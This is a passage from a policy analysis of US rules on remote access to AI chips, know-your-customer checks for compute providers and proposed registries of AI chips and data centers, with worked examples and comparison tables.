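The duty falls on the owner, the operator of the data center or another party making the transfer. In the invented example, suppose V's site is in Norway and a Shanghai company buys 60% of D. D's 90,000 chips would be nearly 120 times the threshold if they were H100s. V holds title, but C runs the machines and has the contract with D, so C is the likelier applicant, though the rule's wording could cover V too. BIS therefore doesn't have to decide which of them controls the chips. V might not learn about the sale of D's shares unless its lease required C to report it.

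Data centers that already served covered companies above the threshold before publication have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Without one, they "face future export restrictions", which could mean a growing cloud company loses its supply of new chips. Shipments already on their way on November 19 have until December 21 to arrive, if they meet certain conditions.

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shopper or videos for a social media user, because it considers them a smaller security threat. A Chinese social media company could therefore rent 5,000 H100s abroad to rank videos without triggering the license requirement, but using the same chips to train a large language model would trigger it. The parent, contract and machines would be the same in both cases, so the provider couldn't tell them apart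 by tracing ownership and would have to know something about the workload.

### The exclusion for American groups

The rule separately requires a license to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these five countries too high, and the Commerce Secretary can add others.

Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are excluded from this requirement if the party sending or transferring the chips meets a reporting duty. Microsoft could receive chips for a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor would need one. Both would still need a license to provide compute above the threshold to a covered company. The reports could give the US government a partial record of American groups' chips in the five countries.

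Special purpose vehicles complicate the exclusion. Suppose vehicle V has a site in Malaysia and an American parent, the fund F, but C, a Singapore company, will operate the chips for 15 years. Morrison Foerster summarizes the exclusion as covering qualifying "ultimate consignees or end users". The chips need no license if V's status as the recipient is enough, but they do need one if BIS treats C as the end user.

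### What counts as an ultimate parent

BIS's May guidance applies the ultimate-parent test without defining "ultimate parent", and the export regulations don't appear to contain a general definition. Accountants use the term for the company at the top of a group, which consolidates all the others in its accounts. Under that definition, a parent normally needs a majority of the votes or some other form of control. BIS could read the term more broadly, and exporters have no ownership percentage to rely on, whereas the Affiliates Rule would give them one.

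The difference between the two rules is clearest in cases where no company holds a simple majority:

| Company buying or renting chips | Ultimate-parent test | Affiliates Rule, if it were in force |
|---|---|---|
| A joint venture run from Malaysia, owned half by a Chinese company and half by a Malaysian one | Unclear, because neither partner has a majority | Covered if the Chinese partner is listed |
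| A Singapore fund with 70% of its money from Chinese companies | Probably not covered if a Singapore manager controls it | Covered if listed investors own at least 50% |
| A Singapore company in which a Chinese company owns 30% and supplies most of the business | Probably not covered | Not covered at 30%, though a listed shareholder is a warning sign |
| A Singapore company that one person living in Shanghai owns outright | Not covered on a literal reading | Covered only if that person is listed |

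Under the banking test, the Chinese company with 30% would control the Singapore company, but a large minority shareholder seems to have no effect on the result of the ultimate-parent test. This also applies when the shareholder is foreign and the company is Chinese. The Dutch investment group Prosus is Tencent's largest shareholder, with a little under a quarter of the shares, but nobody treats Tencent as a Dutch company.

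A company could change its result under the headquarters test by moving its headquarters, even if its owners stay the same. Manus, a developer of AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Such a move changes the result only if it is real and no parent remains in China. If the founders and most engineers stay in Beijing and only the registered office moves, BIS could reasonably conclude that the headquarters never left. The rules would be easier to apply if BIS specified which facts matter, such as where senior managers work or where the board meets.

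Beneficial-ownership rules would identify the Shanghai owner in the table as the beneficial owner of the Singapore company, wherever the company has its head office. The ultimate-parent test, however, stops at the Singapore company because there is no company above it.

There is a good case for tracing ownership only as far as the parent company's head office. Governments can give orders to a company through its head office, staff and licenses, and the head office's location is usually public. A test based on owners' nationality would affect many people with no connection to the Chinese state, and exporters would have to collect passports from private investors. The drawback of a head-office test is that it can miss a company that a wealthy individual owns personally, even though it would catch the same stake held through a Beijing company.

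The November rule partly makes up for this. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires companies to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls them, even through intermediaries. A seller would therefore need to find out about the Shanghai owner, even though this ownership doesn't trigger the license requirement by itself. Presumably the seller should then look more closely at who will use the chips. The duty to investigate is broader than the test for requiring a license, and sellers may find it hard to know when they have done enough.

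### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based data center business whose suppliers include Nvidia, according to a report by The Hill cited in Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). In October 2025, The New York Times reported that Megaspeed had split from the Chinese video game company 7Road in 2023 and had since bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. The newspaper also said the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around export rules. Singapore's police said they were looking into possible breaches of local law.

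Megaspeed said it complied with the law, including US export controls. Nvidia said it had made its own inquiries and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its chips. It described Megaspeed as wholly owned and operated outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. The investigations were still open at the time of those reports, which is not evidence that Megaspeed broke the law.

If Nvidia's description of the ownership is correct, Megaspeed had no Chinese ultimate parent and didn't need a license on that ground. Its history as part of a Chinese group wouldn't matter, because the test concerns the present parent. If a Chinese company had kept control through nominees or a private agreement, the same purchases would have needed a license, even though the share register might look identical.

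The ultimate-parent test is harder to apply to funding. Megaspeed, founded in 2023, would have needed a lot of outside money to buy $2 billion of chips, from investors, lenders or customers paying in advance. A customer that had paid for most of the hardware could strongly influence how Megaspeed used it. But prepayment doesn't make a customer a parent, so an exporter could know where the money came from and still conclude that it didn't need a license.

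Before November 2026, a company without a Chinese parent could lawfully rent chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. Now Megaspeed's customers may determine whether it needs a license. If $2 billion bought 50,000 H100s, at an assumed $40,000 each including the servers, renting just over 1.5% of them to covered companies would exceed the threshold. New shipments to Singapore or Malaysia would also need a license regardless of the customers, because by all accounts Megaspeed has no American parent. BIS could then examine the company before the chips shipped, instead of trying to establish its ownership afterwards.

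### Costs, uncertainty and the case for the rule

The remote-access rule has already affected business, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. It counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, as reported by AIAIAI.FYI. This figure measures disruption more than lasting cost. Some of the business may return once BIS grants licenses or providers find other customers, and some of it is presumably what the government meant to stop.

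Morrison Foerster's objections concern legal uncertainty. The firm says the threshold and the method of adding up data centers are important subjects for comment, and it calls some of BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". BIS opinions from 2009 and 2014 favored cloud services, so operators have a strong argument that they could lawfully rent to Chinese customers before the rule. Even if they are right, BIS's threat of future restrictions puts pressure on them.

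The rule's authorship may add to the uncertainty, because companies will depend on BIS to interpret a rule that other parts of the government reportedly wrote. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write.

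Supporters see the rule as the obvious completion of the controls on physical shipments. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar said it would help close loopholes that China had exploited "for years". BIS argues that covered companies could use rented chips to train models that support weapons development, espionage and cyberattacks. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* shows that the idea wasn't new, although Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) presents the rule as the first policy response to a controversy over Nvidia's former chief executive.

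The supporters are right that renting chips doesn't make a developer's model less capable. The strongest counterargument is that a developer who rents can be cut off. A Malaysian provider can suspend a Chinese customer, and the US government can put pressure on the provider, but neither can easily switch off chips inside China. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may move training to China and use foreign data centers mainly to run finished models. It also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China. If that is roughly correct, some developers have an alternative to renting, and the rule could leave them with less compute but firmer control over it.

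## Identity checks by compute providers

The remote-access rule gives compute providers a reason to find out where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. KYC checks go further, because they are meant to identify the people behind the customer. Banks have done these checks for decades, and several proposals would have compute providers do the same.

### From banks to data centers

| Step | What a bank does | What a compute provider could do |
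|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Records the company's name, address and proof of incorporation | The same, and also records where the customer will use the service from |
| Identify the beneficial owner | Asks who owns a large stake or controls the company | The same |
| Verify | Compares the answers with identity documents and official registers | The same, and also looks at payment details and internet addresses |
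| Watch for change | Looks for payments that don't fit the customer's business | Looks for computing that doesn't fit the customer's stated project |
| Look harder at risky customers | Asks where the money came from | Asks who is paying for the compute and what it is for |
| Report | Tells the authorities about suspicious activity | Tells a regulator about high-risk customers or very large training runs |

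The first three steps need little adaptation. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, expect customers to have the documents ready because their banks will have asked for them. Monitoring is harder to adapt because a compute provider can measure how much computing a customer does but usually can't see what it is for, whereas a bank can see who pays whom.

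Reporting needs an agency that can act on the reports. Banks send their reports to FinCEN, which had a 2024 budget of $229 million. No agency handles such reports from compute providers, so Egan and Heim propose a new unit in the Commerce Department.

### Proposals for the largest customers

Egan and Heim propose that providers check only customers whose total computing reaches roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Providers would get one warning when a customer reached 50% of this threshold and another at 80%, and would cut off anyone who reached it without passing the check. They would keep the records themselves and report only customers that fit a government's high-risk profile. Warning signs would include being on a sanctions or export list, having unclear funding, and requesting far more compute than today's leading models need.

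Heim and colleagues propose that providers check customers, keep records, secure AI models against theft and cut off rule-breakers. They build on President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which used a threshold of 10^26 operations for a single training run.

An H100 running at 34% of its peak speed, the rate assumed in the paper, does about 336 trillion operations a second. Reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 38,000 H100s and cost about $165 million at $2 per chip-hour. The paper gives a figure of around 60,000 chips, which seems too high for these assumptions. In the invented example, developer D's 90,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 38 days if they were H100s. A customer with 758 H100s, enough to trigger the November export rule, would need more than 12 years.

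### What providers already know

A provider has to record which chips a customer rented, and for how long, to bill for them. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours of use gives an upper limit on the customer's computing. Many providers also track power use and the traffic between machines to keep the service running. These records can help distinguish training from other work, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanging data with each other, with little traffic to the internet.

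In one test that Heim and colleagues cite, software correctly identified the type of AI job 95% of the time. The test jobs were tidier than real ones, and even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are training runs that it must report. Software that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job would find nine or ten of the training runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. The provider would have to ask those customers what they were doing.

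Providers know less about who their customers are. When the Commerce Department asked cloud companies in 2021 what they collected before opening an account, the only uniform practice they described was collecting an email address and a payment method. But customers who spend tens of millions of dollars usually negotiate with a sales team, which will want to know who will pay.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

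The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have covered far more customers by requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including people on free trials. A 2021 executive order had called for such checks because foreign hackers were renting American servers and abandoning them before investigators could catch up. Biden's 2023 order added requirements that providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and that they make foreign resellers check their own customers.

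The proposal defined a beneficial owner much as the Corporate Transparency Act does, as someone with substantial control or a 25% stake. The bureau did not define "substantial control" and asked for comments on its meaning.

The definition would probably cover D's senior officers. Cloud company C owns 20% of D, and Q owns 60% of C, so Q indirectly owns only 12% of D. The definition would cover Q only if C's position as D's supplier and shareholder amounted to substantial control. C itself would have to make that judgment about its majority owner.

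| | Egan and Heim | Heim and colleagues | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Those near or above the threshold | The same, and also companies that use their own compute | All foreign customers, and American companies with foreign beneficial owners |
| Threshold | About the compute used to train GPT-4 | 10^26 operations, in their US example | None for identity checks. The department would set one for reports on AI training |
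| Information about people | Directors, and beneficial owners' birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and ID numbers | Identity records, with deeper checks on risky customers | Names, addresses, payment sources, phone numbers, and email and internet addresses |
| Information about use | Stated purpose, chip-hours and any subtenants | Chip types, chip-hours, power use and network traffic | Whether a large training run took place |
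| Who holds it | The provider, which reports high-risk customers | The provider, which reports large runs or suspected violations | The provider, for two years after the account closes or was last used. It reports foreign training runs |

All three schemes focus mainly on the customer, but the 2024 proposal would also have made each provider report the number and locations of its own foreign beneficial owners. Providers would not have had to name these owners, so the government would have learned little about who controlled each provider.

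The department estimated the total cost at about $270,000 to $172 million a year. For the low figure it assumed 25 affected companies, and for the high one it counted every American telecommunications reseller. It estimated that each check would take about 20 minutes and cost $39, but it assumed at most 1,000 new accounts per company a year. A cloud company that opened a million foreign accounts would spend $39 million on these checks alone.

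No final rule appears to have followed by December 2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reporting duty. The 2021 order, from Trump's first term, still appears to support the identity checks.

The government has since put more of the work of checking customers on chip sellers. After it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it issued guidance telling sellers to investigate cloud companies more closely when they saw warning signs, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*.

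### Customers who resell capacity

Suppose D rents 30,000 of its chips to another developer, E. C knows who D is, but only D knows who E is. Under the 2024 proposal, D would have to run its own identity checks. If D were a foreign company, C would also have to report on D's checks every year, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that D hadn't fixed serious failures.

The department estimated that explaining the rules to foreign resellers would cost each provider $15,730. It couldn't estimate how many such resellers there were, because providers keep this confidential. Enforcement would cost more. If C ended its relationship with D, it would cut off D's own work on the other 60,000 chips and lose a customer worth about $1.6 billion a year, so C would have good reason to accept D's assurances about E.

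### Purchases split among companies or providers

Banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers have tried to avoid these reports by making several smaller transactions. A compute customer could similarly divide its purchases among related companies or several providers.

A single provider can often connect related accounts through their owners and payment details, but connecting accounts at different providers is harder. Heim and colleagues argue that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer would have to split its work among more than ten large providers to stay below a threshold set near today's level. That argument applies to models far above the threshold, but a model just above it would need only a few providers. If three providers each supplied 40% of the threshold, the total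 would be 120%, and none of them would receive the 50% warning.

The proposed remedy is for providers to compare customer lists. Two companies can use cryptographic methods to find which customers they share without revealing the rest of either list. But competitors that exchange information about customers risk breaking antitrust law, and a provider that also develops AI could learn how much compute its rivals were buying. Egan and Heim want the antitrust authorities to publish guidance first.

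### Shell companies and later changes of control

A customer can also hide behind a shell company. Because few customers would reach a high threshold, Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators could check some of them directly. Heim and colleagues add that providers could commission intelligence reports, as banks sometimes do for risky clients. Such work would cost far more than $39 per customer, but it would be a small expense on a $100 million contract.

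Official registers would help less than Egan and Heim expected in 2023. They hoped the new US reporting scheme would make it easier to find out who owns shell companies, but American companies no longer have to report their owners to it. A provider would have to rely on documents from the customer, or on another country's register if it could get access.

Even an accurate check can go out of date. D's contract lasts five years, and its founders could sell the company in the second year. The 2024 proposal would have required customers to tell the provider about new beneficial owners, and providers to recheck their information periodically. A customer trying to conceal its new owners might not report the sale, though a new source of payment or a sudden change in login locations could reveal it. C's contract could also let it suspend service until it had verified the new owners. This would make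 the check more effective but also give C another way to withhold compute from D.

### Compute that a company uses itself

In the example, C keeps 10,000 chips for its own use, so it has no customer to check for that part of the site, and relying on C to report itself would be strange. For such cases, Heim and colleagues suggest inspections, protection for whistleblowers, and rules to keep providers independent of the AI developers they invest in. This gap matters a great deal for concentrated power because companies such as Google and Meta train their models largely on their own chips.

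### Evidence from finance

Egan and Heim describe low compliance by banks with the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did little to enforce them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, and customers also became more evasive.

The best-known test of identity checks examined firms that set up companies for clients. International standards require these firms to identify their customers. In an experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to form a company confidentially. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries. They randomly varied the emails so that some suggested a risk of corruption or terrorist financing, some mentioned the legal rules, and some offered extra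 money for secrecy.

In 48% of replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any. Firms in tax havens complied best. A customer would have had to contact an average of about 25 of them to get an offer of an untraceable company, compared with about 12 firms in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. Mentioning the rules made firms no more careful, but offering to pay extra made them much less likely to ask for certified documents. A 2017 article by Brent Allred and the same three researchers, covering 176 countries, also found that firms in rich countries complied less often than firms in tax havens.

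The experiment measured replies to emails, not completed sales, so some firms might have asked for documents later. It is still strong evidence that requiring identity checks doesn't ensure that sellers do them.

The results probably apply less well to the largest compute contracts. A customer looking for a careless incorporation firm can try hundreds, but only a few companies can supply 38,000 AI chips at one site. Those companies negotiate each deal individually, and a regulator could inspect every company. But having few sellers wouldn't by itself prevent improper deals. If each of five providers had about a one-in-eight chance of making an improper offer, like the firms in rich countries, a customer who tried all five would get one about half the time. At the tax-haven rate of one in 25, the chance would be a little under a fifth.

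The most worrying finding for compute is that an incorporation firm relaxed its checks for a modest extra fee, since a provider that turns D away loses more than a billion dollars a year. Large providers have more to lose from a scandal, but this deters them only if they expect to be caught. The results probably apply more directly to small cloud companies and resellers, which are more numerous and get less attention from regulators.

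The experiment is also evidence against treating domestic customers as safe. The 2024 proposal exempted accounts from verification if the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. Providers would have had to use reasonable diligence with anyone who claimed to be American, but a foreign buyer could try to pass as a domestic customer by using an American shell company. Heim and colleagues would extend the checks to domestic AI developers, mainly because their models could be dangerous too. This would also remove the incentive for foreign buyers to pose as domestic developers.

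### Privacy and competitiveness

Cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' code and data, and customers may fear that identity checks are a first step toward wider surveillance. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme uses records that providers already keep, that it concerns a small number of large companies, and that privacy law protects company data less than personal data. This is a good answer for data on chip-hours, but a weaker one for the home addresses and ID numbers of directors and owners, which are personal data however large the company is.

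The privacy problem is harder across borders. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and American providers that collected identity records on European customers could face similar challenges. Under one proposal, providers would report to the customer's own government if it is a US ally, and that government could share some of the information with the US government. This would protect privacy better, but the US government would depend on other countries to follow up suspicious cases.

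In response to the department's 2021 request for comments, some cloud companies also warned that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries. Egan and Heim accept this risk and want the United States to persuade its allies to adopt the same checks. Heim and colleagues discuss a stronger incentive, selling advanced chips only to countries that take part. That would work only while those countries had no good alternative to American chips.

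A high threshold reduces the burden because the scheme would not affect most customers. Among providers, the burden would fall more heavily on small companies. A large cloud company already has lawyers and fraud investigators, while a small one might have to hire them for a single large customer. If small providers left this part of the market, a few large companies would control even more of the compute available for rent. Exempting small providers would avoid this, but customers with something to hide could then use them to avoid the checks.

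## Proposed registries of AI chips and data centers

With identity checks, each provider keeps its own records, so nobody has a record of the total compute rented by a customer that uses several providers. A compute registry would record in one place AI chips or data centers and who owns, operates and uses them. No country appears to keep one as of December 2026, but researchers have been designing them since at least 2023, and Congress may soon authorize a limited US version.

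### Following each chip from the factory

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a directory of chip owners as part of a scheme for checking how companies train AI models. Inspectors would pick chips at random and examine logs of their past work, so they would first need to know which chips exist and who owns them. The directory would start at the factory, where counting chips looks feasible because fewer than two dozen plants could make suitable ones in 2023. Other firms then cut and package the chips, and whoever held them last would be responsible if any went missing. The directory would link each chip's unique number to its final buyer, and would need updating after a resale or serious damage.

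In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues propose that chip producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. Auditors could then work out who had diverted a missing chip. They are less concerned about secretly made chips because advanced chip factories are so hard to build. They acknowledge that a list of owners reveals little about how chips are used when most AI developers rent them, so they propose that cloud companies report use separately.

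*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes three sets of records. Chipmakers would report their production and sales to one registry. A second registry would hold each chip's serial number, location, declared use and past owners. Cloud companies would keep identity records on their users. To find out who was using a particular chip, an investigator would have to match the cloud company's records to the chip's entry.

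### Recording renters

A proposal posted on an online forum would record chip rentals in the registry itself. An international nonprofit would run the registry, and manufacturers would enter each new chip. The buyer and seller would both confirm each sale, and cloud companies would report each rental within about seven days of its start. A company buying through a shell company would have to name the people behind it.

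The proposal also includes a deposit of perhaps 5% of a chip's price. The manufacturer would pay it, and the nonprofit would return it to the chip's current owner over five years, minus penalties for false entries. If chips cost $40,000 each, the deposits on vehicle V's 100,000 chips would total $200 million. The refund would give V a good reason to keep its own entry correct, but less reason to check what cloud company C reported about D.

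Recording what renters do with the chips would be harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses registries where data center operators list their large jobs, and warns that an operator could make one job look like several. A registry of customers avoids this problem because C's contract with D covers 90,000 chips no matter how D divides its work.

### The Chip Security Act

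As introduced in the Senate, the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would let the Commerce Department keep a record of exported AI chips, with the location and "current end-user" of each. Only companies with export licenses or similar authorizations would have to supply the information. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version for the annual defense bill, would extend this duty to anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards, distributes or exports the chips. Neither version would require the department to keep the record.

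The record wouldn't have to include owners, although the department could verify who they were. "End-user" is also ambiguous for rented chips. If V's site were abroad, the term could mean C, which runs the machines, or D, whose models run on them. The House version excludes chips inside the United States, so the record would leave out Abilene, Hyperion and Colossus 1.

Congress may settle the matter soon. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills on December 3, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three bills will join the defense package. In November, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) listed the Chip Security Act among three candidates.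 The Act is therefore probably in the package, but negotiators could still change or drop the record-keeping power.

### Registering whole clusters

President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster they had above a threshold equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. This requirement ended with the order in 2025.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that governments register every cluster of AI chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Five GB300 chips would exceed this threshold. Governments would have 120 days to submit the register and would update it at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

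The draft requires records of chip location, type, and quantity, serial numbers where available, and the connections between chips. It does not require records of owners or users, because the agreement's purpose is to limit what anyone does with the chips. A government could therefore comply fully without revealing which company controlled a site.

| Proposal | What it lists | Who reports | What triggers an update | Owners or users |
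|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Each chip | Firms in the supply chain, then owners | Resale, damage or loss | Owners |
| Sastry and colleagues | Each chip | Makers, sellers and resellers | A transfer | Owners. Cloud companies report large users separately |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Total output, and each chip | Chipmakers, then holders | A transfer | Owners and declared uses. Cloud companies keep records on users |
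| Forum proposal | Each chip | Makers, buyers, sellers and cloud companies | A sale, rental, loss or destruction | Both |
| Chip Security Act, House version | Each exported chip | Anyone in the supply chain whom the department asks | Not specified | "Current end-user" |
| Draft treaty | Each cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Governments | At least every 90 days, with notice before transfers | Neither |

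Most of these designs would miss some important changes of control because they rely on transfers of chips. If Amazon sold chips and leased them back, the registry would record a new owner even though Amazon still decided how to use them. When SpaceX gave Anthropic the use of all of Colossus 1, the owner's entry would have stayed the same. If a Shanghai company bought 60% of D, even the forum proposal would record nothing, because nobody would have sold or rented a chip. A registry meant to show control would also need updates when a large contract starts or ends, and when the owner, operator or main user gets a new controlling shareholder.

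### Why people register aircraft, ships and land

Registers of other valuable assets work best when an owner who fails to register loses something. An aircraft generally can't fly legally unless a country has registered it. Lenders and lessors also use a separate International Registry under the Cape Town Convention, a treaty on financing mobile equipment. If two lenders have claims on the same aircraft, the one that registered first generally has priority. An unregistered loan is still valid between lender and borrower, but the lender could lose the aircraft to a competing lender, so lenders register without being forced to. The registry identifies airframes and engines by serial number, which lets a lender follow an engine from one aircraft to another.

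Ships need a flag state, and ports may detain or turn away a ship without valid papers. International rules require most large ships on international voyages to carry a history listing the registered owner, the company responsible for running the ship, and anyone who has leased it without a crew. If V's site were a ship, V would be the registered owner and C would be both lessee and operator. D resembles a customer who books most of the cargo space. The ship's history doesn't list such customers or beneficial owners, and shipping groups often put each vessel in its own company.

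The UK's Register of Overseas Entities, which opened in 2022, covers foreign companies that own or buy land. They must declare their beneficial owners and update the information every year. The Land Registry won't record an unregistered company as the new owner of land, so the company can't obtain full legal title. Unregistered companies that already own land can face restrictions on selling or mortgaging it.

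Article 67 of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation makes foreign companies register their owners when they buy a yacht or aircraft for at least €7.5 million, or a car for at least €250,000, for noncommercial use. Adding AI chips would extend the rule from luxury goods to business equipment. A €7.5 million threshold would cover purchases of roughly 200 chips or more. A foreign buyer would have to name its owners, but not the customers who later rented the chips.

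### An equivalent penalty for chips

An AI chip will run whether or not anyone has registered it, so a registry would need to give people a reason to register. One possibility is an international registry that gives priority to the claims of lenders that register chips by serial number. American lenders already file public notices of their claims on borrowers' equipment, but people search these by borrower, not by chip. Countries have negotiated additions to the Cape Town Convention for trains, satellites, and mining and farm equipment. A similar addition for chips would suit debt-financed deals like Valor's, but a company that bought chips with its own cash would have no lender to register them.

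Suppliers could also refuse to deal with unregistered owners. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest cutting off firmware updates, and possibly electricity or internet connections. But the draft treaty's notes point out that owners could choose not to update their firmware. Refusing future orders would probably work better, since companies that want to stay at the frontier keep buying new chips.

These penalties give V a reason to register but do little to get D's name into the record. A law could make large rental contracts unenforceable until the provider registers them. C then couldn't sue D for unpaid rent on an unregistered contract worth about $1.6 billion a year. This would work less well when the customer pays in advance.

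### A sample entry

The Beneficial Ownership Data Standard, which the nonprofit Open Ownership maintains, is a suitable model for registry entries. It has separate statements for companies, people and the relationships between them, with dates and sources. A publisher that can't identify an owner can give a reason instead of leaving the entry blank. The standard also has categories for contractual rights, so it can describe a lease without treating the tenant as a shareholder. A compute registry would have to add a type of statement for the chips or data centers.

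The entry below uses the invented example and assumes that the chips are H100s and that both contracts began on January 1, 2026.

| Field | Entry | Dates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site | Since January 1, 2026 | Maker's serial numbers and a random inspection |
| Legal owner | V, 100,000 chips | Since January 1, 2026 | Bill of sale |
| Operator | C, 100,000 chips | Until December 31, 2040 | Lease |
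| Main user | D, 90,000 chips | Until December 31, 2030 | Reports from both C and D |
| Other user | C, 10,000 chips | Could change at any time | C's report only |
| Power to withhold | C can suspend D for not paying | Until December 31, 2030 | Contract |
| Ultimate parent | For V, fund F on votes, though C may have to consolidate V. C and D are their own ultimate parents | As of June 30, 2026 | Share registers and audited accounts |
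| Beneficial owners | For V, P and R. For C, Q. For D, not established, because D hasn't named its other shareholders | As of June 30, 2026 | Company statements, and identity documents for P, Q and R |

The evidence column matters because some entries are far more reliable than others. A lender that paid for V's chips will have checked who owns them, but the only evidence of how C uses its own 10,000 chips is C's report. When D's contract ends, the registry should mark that row as closed but keep it, so an investigator can later find out who used the site in 2028.

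### The accuracy of self-reported registers

The UK has required companies to list the people with significant control over them since 2016, but for years its company registry published the entries without checking them. *The Companies We Keep* (2018), an analysis of the data by the anti-corruption group Global Witness, found more than 4,000 listed owners who were supposedly under two years old and about 335,000 companies that said they had no owner to list. Many of those companies may have been right, since a company with four equal shareholders has nobody above the 25% threshold. The owners listed as under two were a tiny share of the data, and some were surely typing errors. But this kind of analysis can find only implausible entries, so it would miss a believable false name.

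The land register had a stronger penalty but still left large gaps. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), Arun Advani and colleagues found that the public couldn't see the beneficial owners of about 70% of properties held through overseas companies. An important reason was that the public register left out much of the information about trusts. A company can therefore comply with the rules and get its title without the public learning who its beneficial owners are.

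In November 2025 the UK began requiring new directors and people with significant control to prove their identity, and planned a transition period for existing ones. The checks should remove invented people and make it harder to use a stranger's name. They don't establish that the verified person controls the company, so a nominee with a valid passport can still pass. The transition was due to end in November 2026, too recently for good evidence on how much the checks have improved the accuracy of the company register.

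A chip registry would probably have similar problems with beneficial owners, but its entries on chips would be easier to check. An inspector can visit a data center and look for a chip, which can't be done for control of a company.

### Random checks

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that BIS keep a registry of chip serial numbers and owners and request randomly chosen chips for inspection. The holder would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship each one to a nearby US embassy or similar office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. BIS would return the chip after checking it and could lend a replacement in the meantime.

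A small sample can detect a large diversion. Suppose someone has secretly moved 2,000 of V's 100,000 chips. A request for 150 random chips would have a 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%, chance of including at least one of the missing ones. If only 100 chips are missing, the chance falls to about 14%. The chance depends on the share of chips that are missing, so a larger site would not need a larger sample to detect the same share.

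Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small because data centers already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 GPUs, operators replaced about 0.45% a year, which would mean 450 replacements a year at V's site. A request for 150 chips would add a third to that number. Such a request would be more disruptive with the newest systems, where four chips share one liquid-cooled tray.

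In-person inspections don't require removing chips, but people can stage what inspectors see. A 2026 indictment alleges that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro used dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to hide shipments to China. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that machines work. The Chip Security Act lists "periodic" audits as one option, but Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that holders could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and the Commerce Department could address it by choosing audit dates at random.

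Random requests can only test chips already in the registry. To find unregistered chips, inspectors would have to compare factory output with the registry or search for undeclared data centers. A returned chip also wouldn't show who had been using it. Even if D had sublet its whole share to another developer, every requested chip would still arrive at the embassy on time.

### Cost and the number of chips

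Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that factories make millions of AI chips a year. A registry could handle that many, since the United States alone registers well over 200 million vehicles. Resales would be harder to track. Avellar and Grunewald describe a few major distributors supplying a scattered network of smaller resellers. License records show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many it still has. BIS already requires companies in its validated data center program to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

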